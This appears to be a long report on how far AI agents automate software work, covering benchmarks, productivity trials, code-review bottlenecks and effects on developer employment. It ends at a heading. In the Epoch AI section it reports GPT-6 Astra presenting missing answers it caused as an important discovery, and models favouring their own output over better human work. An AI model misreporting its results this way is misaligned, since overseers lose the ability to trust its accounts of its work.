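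The parts of an operating system depend heavily on each other. A login screen is useless if the keyboard driver doesn't work, and the installer has to write files in a form the storage system can read. The system boots, which is good evidence that a very large group of agents can agree on how their pieces should fit together. If 1,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in 192,000 hours, or 96 working years of 2,000 hours each. That isn't necessarily equal to 96 years of human work, because nobody knows how much of their effort overlapped or was wasted.

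Mediasat describes a similar team of 1,000 agents that took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer could check every step. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. Coordination is easier in a proof because the checker rejects any wrong step. An operating system has only tests, which catch only the mistakes they were written to find.

Much of what makes an operating system usable remains untested. Booting on a laptop doesn't show that the system keeps files intact when the power fails, resists attackers, runs the programs people already own or works on a different laptop. The system also had no users whose complaints could force a design change. The AI could learn from plenty of public code and textbooks on operating systems, but most business software has nothing comparable. Anthropic presented one success at a product launch, which doesn't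 show how often such attempts fail.

### What a complete specification leaves out

Before any of these tests can begin, someone at the library has to decide how often a member may renew a book. Ding and colleagues describe a process in which a person and a model first turn a project's aims into a specification and an agent then builds the software, and they acknowledge that they test only the second step.

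It is hard to test whether AI can find out what people need, because the answer is outside the computer. The nearest thing to a trial is in One Useful Thing, where a professor who teaches entrepreneurship asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. For the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 of those governments. The professor found the plan plausible but stopped at a demonstration, partly because the systems needed to keep the business running didn't exist yet. The model could propose a need that somebody might have, but it is still unknown whether any customer would pay.

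Hidden tests can't settle design trade-offs. The library could store renewals in the old catalogue, which is quick but makes later changes harder, or in a new database, which is cleaner but has to be kept in sync with the old one. Both versions would pass the same tests on the first day. Snorkel AI tries to grade this judgment in Senior SWE-bench, where a solution must be correct and show a senior engineer's taste. The best models fail more than 65% of the time.

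One Useful Thing describes a related weakness in Fable 5.2. The model built a course website that was accurate but dull, and its next attempt looked like a children's game. It fixed each problem in minutes but had not detected any of them itself, so it still needed a person to check its work.

Integration means making new software work with existing systems, such as the catalogue, the member records, a payment company's service and a login system run by an outside firm. The tests mostly avoid this by giving the agent an empty folder in a sealed environment with everything it needs already installed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the models helped its engineers with software migrations (moving software from one system to another) that would otherwise have been infeasible. That is integration work, but the models were helping engineers rather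 than working unaided.

Maintenance is the longest part of a product's life and the part that tests cover worst. The best test of it so far is Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which tracks how code decays as agents keep working on it, through 196 checkpoints in 36 problems. GPT-6 Astra passed 16% of the checkpoints by the strictest score and 69% by the most lenient. Zeng and colleagues found a similar rate to the lower figure when agents had to build on their own earlier code. Other evidence also suggests that models produce messy work. In ProgramBench they tended to put everything in one large file with long functions, which people find hard to maintain. When One Useful Thing asked for a research paper, the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, until the paper was 182 pages long. Software maintained that way would soon become unmanageable.

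### Why a project is more than its tasks

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that these gaps are too interconnected to treat as a list of further tasks for AI to learn one by one. Finishing one part of a project also gives a programmer hints about the rest, such as a quirk in the data, a handy way to test something, or a slight doubt about the design. After twenty such hints, the programmer may rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody puts the hints together.

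The author compares two products from personal experience. In 2005, three people built Writely, which later became Google Docs, and released a first version in about four months. They could keep the entire system in their heads and dealt with problems as they came up. Scalyr, a service for searching the logs that software keeps of its activity, took ten years and about 100 person-years of work by a team that grew to dozens of engineers. Fixing its faults one by one would never have worked, so engineers had to study a month of problems across thousands of servers to find a single change that would prevent a whole class of faults. When the largest customer left, the team spent months deciding that the product's real strength was its speed and low cost, a minor detail in the original plan, and then spent years rebuilding the product around that strength.

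The author believes Writely's methods would have ruined Scalyr, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may still be far from managing a hundred-year one. Some forecasters disagree, arguing that an agent that can plan, notice mistakes and correct them for a month already has the skills to continue indefinitely.

The operating system partly supports these forecasters' view, since a thousand agents with separate memories produced parts that fitted together. But nothing happened during those eight days to make the original plan wrong, and recovering from a wrong plan was the hardest thing Scalyr's team had to do. Agents could use written notes to pass on some of what they learn, if they can tell which details will matter later.

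One could also reply that most products are closer in size to Writely than to Scalyr, but Second Thoughts points out that successful small products tend to grow large, as Writely did.

The same article estimates that AI might handle a project of 100 person-years by the beginning of 2035, based on a time horizon that starts at two hours and doubles every seven months. Starting instead from the 17 hours measured in spring 2026, and doubling every 131 days, gives early 2031. Both dates are for a 50% success rate. They also assume that the trend continues through the change in skills that the article says will slow it down, so if the article is right, both dates are too early.

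### When the employer marks the work

Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own work come closest to measuring whether an organisation could do without its staff. The tasks cover research and design as well as code, and the models have to gather the background themselves and use the ordinary tools. In February, one of Epoch's researchers tried to hand his own job over to AI, and it failed every task. Hong and colleagues report that in the larger test in October, models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment.

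In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about what those models could do. Its code worked as written, but it did not check whether the result made sense. A hidden test can detect that kind of mistake only if someone has foreseen it.

Hong published the next round in November, and again every model fell short. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as the leaders in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Yet the two models are roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index, so results on conventional tests can be a poor guide to how much of a model's work an employer would accept. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle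 for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which means they can't replace human reviewers.

### Which gaps are closing

AI is improving fastest at building software from a complete specification. On E2E-SWE, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 22.6% of the projects, and Opus 5, released by the start of October, completed 67.7%. The failure rate fell from 77% to 32% in less than eight months. At the same proportional rate of decline, it would be about 9% a year later. Some of the gain came from letting the newer model reason for longer, and the last failures may be the hardest to eliminate. Still, models could saturate tests like this one before the end of 2027.

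AI agents complete only a small share of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, but that share is rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, and people compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the score of Opus 4.8. Better harnesses contributed to the increase. Many of the projects are in fields such as architecture and video, so the figures are only a rough guide to software.

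If the two rounds are comparable, the best score on Epoch's own tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. The whole gain came from Anthropic's model, since OpenAI's newer model did no better than its predecessor. One improvement by one company is not enough to establish how fast scores are rising.

Taste and upkeep have improved much less, judging by the little evidence there is. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 34.7% on Senior SWE-bench. On SlopCode Bench, GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol by two points on the strictest score but did slightly worse on the most lenient. Either these abilities improve slowly, or companies have not yet put much effort into training them, in which case they could improve quickly once somebody finds a good way to grade them.

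Nobody has a good measure of whether AI can find out what users need, or run a product for years. Researchers could roughly test whether an agent can run a product for years by giving it the 2021 version of a real program, then the bug reports, security warnings and rule changes from the next five years, in order. But current models' training data probably includes what happened in those years. Avoiding this problem would require a private product whose history is not in any model's training data, and a company willing to share every complaint it received.

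## Why does faster coding lead to so little extra finished software?

AI agents can often build a small program from a complete specification, yet developers who use them release only moderately more software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that among developers who adopted all three generations of tools, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Part of the difference may come from how the economists measured it, but most of it probably comes from the work between writing code and releasing it, much of which people still do themselves.

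### Adopters and their counterparts a year earlier

The economists studied more than 100,000 developers by combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used its Copilot tools. Other companies' agents leave traces that identify their users. Claude Code, for example, reads its instructions from a file with a standard name.

Developers often take up a new tool at the start of a busy period, so simply comparing their output before and after would credit the tool with work they would have done anyway. In a matched event study, researchers pair each adopter with a similar person who did not adopt, and follow both for the same number of weeks. Here each counterpart had a similar record of commits over the previous 12 weeks and opened a pull request on the matching date one year earlier. The economists went back a year because a developer with no visible AI use in 2025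 might have been using it privately. But this means that anything else that helped developers during 2025, such as better chatbots, could be counted as an effect of the agents.

The study compared each person's output with their own average before that date, focusing on weeks 21 to 30 afterwards, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. Autocomplete raised commits by 36%. Agents that work beside a developer added 109 percentage points, and agents that work alone added another 34, bringing the cumulative increases to roughly 40%, 140% and 180%.

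The economists ran the same comparison on two products without AI to see how much a busy period alone could raise output. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed a burst of activity but no lasting gain. Developers who began using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, were still making 23% more commits months later. Even if Docker caused none of that increase, the increase from agents is far larger. The timing also suggests that the models caused the gain. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out, while the gain from autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, stayed level. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites three randomised trials of autocomplete with 4,867 developers, in which the AI assistance raised completed tasks by 26%.

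The 180% is the gain for the average developer, and total output can grow by much less. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The data show a similar pattern. Agents that work beside a developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

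The release figure also covers fewer people. The economists could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had issued a release shortly before adopting the tool, which left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users. These are probably more active developers, who gain less from AI on every measure, so the change in sample explains part of the fall from 180% to 30%. It can't explain most of the fall, because the gains shrink in the same way among developers at every level of activity. The figure also leaves out anyone who released a first product because AI made it possible.

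Release counts also don't reflect what is in each release. A team that releases whatever is ready on the first of each month will make 12 releases a year, even if each one contains three times as many features as before. And the study covers only public projects, so it leaves out most of the software that companies write for sale or for their own staff.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

A bottleneck is a stage of production that limits total output no matter how fast the other stages become. Suppose an agent writes the library's renewal button in an hour, but the colleague who has to check it is busy until Thursday. Readers get the button no sooner than if the agent had taken two days.

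How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the material that arrives at a stage of software production and the human work done there, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time.

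A simple illustration, which is not the paper's own calibration, has just two inputs with equal shares:

*Y* = [½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3)]^(−1/3)

*A* is the AI's output, *H* is human work and *Y* is finished software. All three start at 1. The −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If *A* rises to 2.8, a gain of 180%, *Y* rises by only 24%. If *A* becomes unlimited, its term drops to zero and *Y* rises by 26%. So nearly tripling AI output gives almost all the gain that raising it alone can give. Increasing *H* by 10% at that point would raise *Y* by another 9.5%, several times more than making *A* unlimited would.

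The limit depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same equal shares, unlimited *A* would double output at an elasticity of 0.5 and raise it eightfold at 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 or above, output would have no limit.

Demirer and colleagues apply this reasoning five times in succession, as lines of code become files, files become commits and so on up to releases. If the output of one layer rises by a factor *A* and human work stays the same, the next layer's output rises by a factor of

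[*θA*^(−3) + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

where *θ* is the weight on the material from the layer below. They chose the elasticity and *θ* to fit the results for autocomplete, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, and got a *θ* of 0.75. In the table, the model columns apply the formula with these values to each tool's measured gain in lines.

| Layer | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Agents beside a developer, measured | Same agents, model |
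|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% | (starting point) |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The model fits autocomplete fairly well. It implies that even an unlimited supply of lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%, and that autocomplete had already delivered nearly all of that gain. Agents that work beside a developer raised releases by 20%, which is more than that limit. They must therefore be helping with later stages too, for example by summarising changes for the person who has to approve them.

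The economists call their model highly stylised, and two numbers fitted to five results can't establish how software production works. The model also keeps human work at each stage fixed, while a real team could move people from writing code to checking it, which would raise output further. The estimated gains vary widely between tools. Claude Code users issued 29% more releases, but Codex users issued almost no more, although their own commits rose by 94%.

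### More apps, but no more use

App stores provide a separate check that includes first-time developers. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 a month. The number on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little.

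Demirer and colleagues then measured total use of each month's new apps over their first three months, counting ratings in Apple's store and downloads in Google's and Chrome's. Total use was roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The economists conclude that the extra apps aren't giving people products better suited to their tastes, since such apps would attract at least a small audience. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because if the number of new apps doubled while the share with ten or more ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third. But total use did not rise, as it would have if many of the new apps had won new users without taking them from other new apps.

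Low use could mean that the apps are worse, or that people have only so much attention and search rankings show them a limited number of products. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Agents had also been in wide use for barely a year, and a product often needs several rounds of changes before it finds an audience.

### The queue for review

Public projects and app stores are weak evidence about companies that write software for paying customers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 such firms through an analytics platform that records pull requests, planned tasks and meetings. They compared early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. The comparison is valid if the timing of adoption had little to do with how fast a firm was growing, which is plausible because security checks and legal approval take much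 longer at some firms than at others.

After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants had raised these measures by 12%, 9% and 5%, though of those three increases only the one in commits was statistically clear. These gains are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they are averages over everyone in a firm, including people who ignored the new tools.

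Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that firms completed and put into service, as well as whole projects or features. Both counts rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from no change, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12% from agents. To check whether firms were completing bigger tasks instead of more of them, the researchers predicted how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average. This partly answers the worry that counting releases ignores what is in them.

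They trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A small rise in code can have this effect when reviewers are already busy. Suppose a team can review 50 pull requests a week and receives 45. If agents raise the number it receives by 23%, to about 55, the queue grows by five every week until people write less, review less carefully or spend more time reviewing. If each change also needs more revision, the team can review fewer than 50 a week.

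Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at these firms. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. For engineers, they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a moderate loss of engineering jobs would be hard to see in these data.

### How much faster is the coding itself?

Commits record changes to code, so counting them doesn't measure how much time AI saves. If AI saved less time than the commit counts suggest, the small increase in releases would be less puzzling. METR has tried several times to measure the time savings directly.

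Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the first trial, from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own work on major open-source projects, most small enough to finish in an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take, and each was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

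The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial is good evidence that these developers weren't saving much time, but only a rough estimate of how much they lost. They also knew their projects extremely well, which leaves an assistant less to contribute. The result most likely to hold up is the gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what the researchers measured.

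METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change in time.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier, and developers who ran several agents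 at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

Withholding the tasks where AI helps most lowers the measured time saving. If AI saves 5% of the time on eight tasks and 90% on two others, and the developer withholds those two, the trial will report a saving of 5%. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall but 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help most. One would expect this pattern if developers withheld the tasks with the most to gain, though no reanalysis can recover those tasks.

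Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but across three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates were only 1.4 to 2 times as high. This gap suggests another reason why faster coding yields little extra finished software. Like Karpathy, people may now take on projects that were not worth building by hand, and many of those may add little value.

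Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. The researchers also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could see public work from two of them and were confident that both had overstated their gains.

Self-reports have since grown more extreme. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said in October that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated a far smaller effect on the pace of Anthropic's model development, which it said had doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence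 and warned that individual gains don't speed up the whole company equally. Better models also depend on computing power and on experiments that take time to run, so even if each person really were 12 times as productive, the pace of progress may have no more than doubled.

Some of the confusion arises because studies measure "productivity" differently. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study uses about five. They conclude that the tools can help but that no simple answer holds in every setting. Still, both the trials and the GitHub data show that gains grew between early 2025 and early 2026.

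### What happens after the merge

Extra code also creates later work. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and traced what happened to each line of code after developers merged it into the main version. They compared lines that agents wrote or helped write with lines from people.

Later commits changed or deleted lines written by AI agents about as often as lines written by people, but the agents' lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate (interval 5% to 112%), mostly because of bugs. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents' code also produced more security warnings, especially severe ones. Some of the code counted as human probably came from AI that left no trace, which would make the true difference larger than measured.

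A gap of 1.3 percentage points leads to more bug fixes as the amount of code grows. Suppose a team that used to merge 1,000 lines a week now merges 2,000, all from agents. At these rates, about 80 of each week's lines will need a bug fix within six months, compared with 27 before. Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to their own code, and people made the rest. In projects with more agent-written code at the end of one month, corrections also made up a larger share of the next month's commits, both overall and among the commits people made.

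Code can become harder to work with even when it has no bugs. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared projects that adopted agents, mostly in mid-2025, with similar projects that had not. Warnings from automatic checking tools rose by about 18%, and a standard score for how hard code is to follow rose by about 39%. In projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, developers also made 36% more commits. In projects that already used AI inside their code editors, commits rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance, and the estimates had turned negative by the sixth month.

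So some teams may have ended up with more complex code but no lasting gain in speed. The evidence is weaker for the second group, because it contained only 117 projects and their code had begun to grow more complex two months before they adopted agents. Most of the data also predate Opus 4.5. But an earlier study of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found a similar pattern, in which speed rose briefly and then more complex code slowed later work. Code that is written quickly but needs more maintenance can raise the number of commits for months without adding many releases.

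Reviewing code before merging it seems to reduce the damage. Xia and Miller found that each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more later maintenance of agents' code relative to people's. But skipping reviews is the easiest way for teams to clear the queue of pull requests that agents create.

### Can AI widen the bottleneck?

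The economists expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks, Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Each generation of tools has helped with later stages of the work than the one before, and a model that writes better code also leaves reviewers less to do.

There is some evidence that the stages after coding have improved too. Agents that work beside a developer raised releases by about twice as much as autocomplete did, and by more than faster typing alone could explain. But they raised commits by about three times as much, so a smaller share of the gain reached users. The rise in releases was 28% as large as the rise in commits for autocomplete, and 19% as large for these agents. By this measure, the writing of code has improved faster than the later stages.

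Companies have also begun to automate parts of review. According to Bhati, a Google developer spends about 60 minutes on the average change between sending it for review and submitting it, mostly answering comments. Google has one system that proposes edits to resolve those comments. Another, which checks code against the company's recommended practices, is available to tens of thousands of developers. If such tools cut the 60 minutes to 30, the same people could get twice as many changes through review in the same time.

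In the two-input illustration, with AI output already at 2.8, doubling the amount of work humans can get through would raise finished software from 1.24 to 2.27. Because review is the bottleneck, extra code adds almost nothing, and a fairly modest increase in review speed could raise output more than years of faster coding have.

Teams may be able to limit the extra complexity as well. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked which projects from Agarwal and colleagues' earlier study stored shared instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards, alongside the code. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% in those without instruction files and by 27% in those with them. Both groups made more commits. The researchers warn that careful teams may be more likely to write instructions, in which case adding them to a careless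 team's project would change little.

A harder problem is deciding whether to trust AI review. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains that a change is sound if one model writes it and another approves it. Two models trained in similar ways may overlook the same mistake, and Epoch AI's tests showed models favouring their own work. Automated tests and security scanners are more independent, but they miss faults that nobody foresaw. Many companies will probably still decide that human review isn't worth the wait for low-risk changes, such as corrections to a help page. To drop human review for its payment system, a company would need a record showing that AI review catches at least as many serious faults as people do.

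The most optimistic evidence comes from METR's work at Anthropic, which found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the company's models from improving over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion after changing its mind several times during the assessment. Anthropic is an unusual case because its researchers build tools largely for themselves and can quickly tell whether a change helped. A firm that sells software to the public also has to help people find it and persuade them to use it, and faster review does neither.

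## What has partial automation done to software jobs?

An intermediate system can destroy software jobs or create them. It reduces the human work that goes into each piece of software, but it also makes software cheaper, so people buy more. The balance depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of *e*, halving the price multiplies the amount people buy by 2^*e*. If AI halves the labour needed per unit of software and prices fall in step, employment changes by a factor of

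½ × 2^*e* = 2^(*e*−1)

When *e* is 0.5, people buy 1.41 times as much software, and employment falls to 0.71 of its old level. When *e* is 1, they buy twice as much, and employment stays the same. When *e* is 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as much, and employment rises to 1.41 times its old level.

AI probably hasn't halved the labour yet. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted all three generations of tools increased their releases by 30%. If releases are a fair measure of output, and every developer gained as much, employment would change by a factor of 1.3^(*e*−1), which is 0.88, 1 or 1.14 for the same three elasticities. The formula therefore predicts only modest changes so far.

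Two of the formula's assumptions favour workers. One is that prices fall as fast as the labour needed per unit. Prices can fall more slowly, because a company also has to pay for computing and sales and may keep part of the saving as profit. If labour per unit halves but the price drops by only a quarter, employment falls to 77% of its old level even when *e* is 1.5, and it grows only if *e* exceeds 2.4.

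The other assumption is that people do all the remaining work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops it by simulating a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for the same positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. The increase nearly vanished at elasticities of 4 and 8, because firms grew enough to employ both people and AI workers. AI did about a third of the work in every case. These figures depend on how the simulated market works, but they show that an elasticity just above 1 may not protect jobs.

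### How much more software would people buy?

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats how strongly demand responds to price (*e*) as an open empirical question, and the best evidence on it is indirect. The economist James Bessen estimates that US software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown by about 9.3% a year. His *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) reports that output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. If prices fell as fast as output per developer rose, and nothing else affected demand, *e* would be between 1.5 and 2.3. But people also bought more software because they got smartphones and faster internet connections, so the true figure is probably lower.

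Demand can also become less elastic over time. In the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make cloth, yet textile employment grew for over a century because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. Meyersohn reports in *The demise of software engineering jobs has been greatly exaggerated* that consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. By the mid-20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer increased sales much, and jobs disappeared. Bessen thinks the same could happen to software one day, though not soon.

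In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the flat use of new phone apps doesn't mean this point is close. They point out that apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, while businesses still do many things by hand that software could do. This is plausible, but neither they nor Bessen can say how much more software businesses would buy at half the price.

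### Who is getting hired

Engineers have fared better than most of their colleagues. The *State of Talent Report* (2026) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, compares recent hiring with 2019 at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and at early-stage startups.

| Change in hiring since 2019 | Large technology companies | Early-stage startups |
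|---|---|---|
| All roles | −25% | −4% |
| Engineering | −11% | +7% |
| Product management | −39% | +2% |
| Marketing | −36% | −18% |
| Design | −48% | −22% |
| New graduates | −65% | −76% |

IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* explains that SignalFire chose 2019 for comparison because it was the last typical year before the pandemic. The choice of year matters because the large companies were hiring 63% more people at the 2022 peak than in 2019. Their total hiring has fallen by 54% from that peak.

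The mix of engineers has changed too. Front-end engineers, who build the parts of a program that users see, saw their share of engineering roles fall by about 25% between early 2022 and early 2026. SignalFire attributes the drop to AI letting other engineers build these parts themselves. Specialists in AI and machine learning gained share over roughly the same period.

Job advertisements also slumped and then partly recovered. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, notes that US software postings peaked before ChatGPT existed. They fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, then levelled off. By April 2026 they were up 11% on the year, according to Meyersohn, and in October Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a 15% rise, led by senior and AI-related roles. This recovery happened while coding agents were becoming much more capable.

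But job advertisements are an unreliable guide to how easily people find work. Chain of Thought's *Is AI taking software engineering jobs?* (2026) cites hiring data showing that applications have risen by 239% since ChatGPT came out, while the number reaching the hiring stage has fallen by 75%. AI makes it easy to send dozens of applications, and employers use more automation to reject them. Finding a job can therefore become much harder even when the number of jobs hardly changes.

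Official statistics show that software employment has kept growing, but more slowly than before. Bessen counts 2.5 million US software developers in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Lemire (2026) reports in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that their average pay has risen slightly since 2021. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) studied a broader group of about 5.7 million people in occupations that rely on programming. The group grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT and by only about 1% a year afterwards.

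Employment has fallen most clearly among beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month to compare employment in November 2022 and June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the losses came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving.

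The 19% covers young workers in all the exposed occupations, including customer service and much office work, not just programmers. The estimates hardly change when the economists leave out computer occupations, but adjusting for education weakens them considerably. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations lost 18 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. A government survey also shows a much smaller gap between 2022 and 2024, about 2 points, which could be chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

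### Interest rates, the pandemic and AI

Three other changes could each have reduced hiring even without AI. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates made it more expensive to fund companies that weren't yet profitable. As the pandemic eased, people spent less online, and companies that had hired for a lasting boom had too many staff. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also made companies deduct the cost of software development, including salaries, over several years instead of all at once.

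Crane and Soto try to isolate AI's effect by asking whether coders became a smaller share of the workforce in their own industries. If high interest rates force a software publisher to cut a tenth of its staff across the board, coders' share stays the same, but if AI lets the publisher manage with fewer coders, their share falls. They found that coder employment had grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than the growth of coders' industries would imply, which amounts to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. They don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many people who would have become coders found other work.

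The economists' evidence on timing is mixed. The gap widened mostly from mid-2024, when AI tools were good enough to matter, but a statistical test dates one break to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. About half of the results lose statistical significance when they widen or narrow their definition of a coder.

Interest rates explain little of the gap among young workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to rates, their estimate fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 points, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The pandemic explains more. By mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed occupations had gained 13 points on those in the least exposed. They have since lost about 30 points, but the first 13 only reversed that gain.

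The strongest evidence that AI itself reduces hiring comes from differences in when large firms bought Copilot. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 multinational firms that kept their code on GitHub and reviewed their software contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed. Firms with early reviews tended to get Copilot sooner, because a new tool is easier to buy when the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers are already meeting. Their earlier start was unrelated to their hiring plans, and they faced the same economy as firms with later reviews.

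A year after its contract review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review, and its technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Raymond and Dillon estimate from these differences that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29% at firms that adopted it because of when their review took place. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Firms hired as many experienced engineers as before but chose people with about 1.3 more years of potential experience. Contract reviews had no effect on hiring before Copilot's launch or on the hiring of accountants, which supports the claim that Copilot caused the decline.

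Adopting firms did not lose more staff. The average firm had been making 55 technical hires a quarter, and the estimate implies a fall to 39. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is a small change in a workforce of 8,000, so total technical employment barely moved in the first year. Even a sudden drop in hiring reduces the number of jobs only gradually if departures don't also rise.

Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to the wider economy. Their data end in June 2025 and cover only Copilot's autocomplete and chat, so the effect of today's agents could be larger. The effect on the profession as a whole could also be smaller, because small firms may have hired beginners whom large firms turned away.

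### Layoffs blamed on AI

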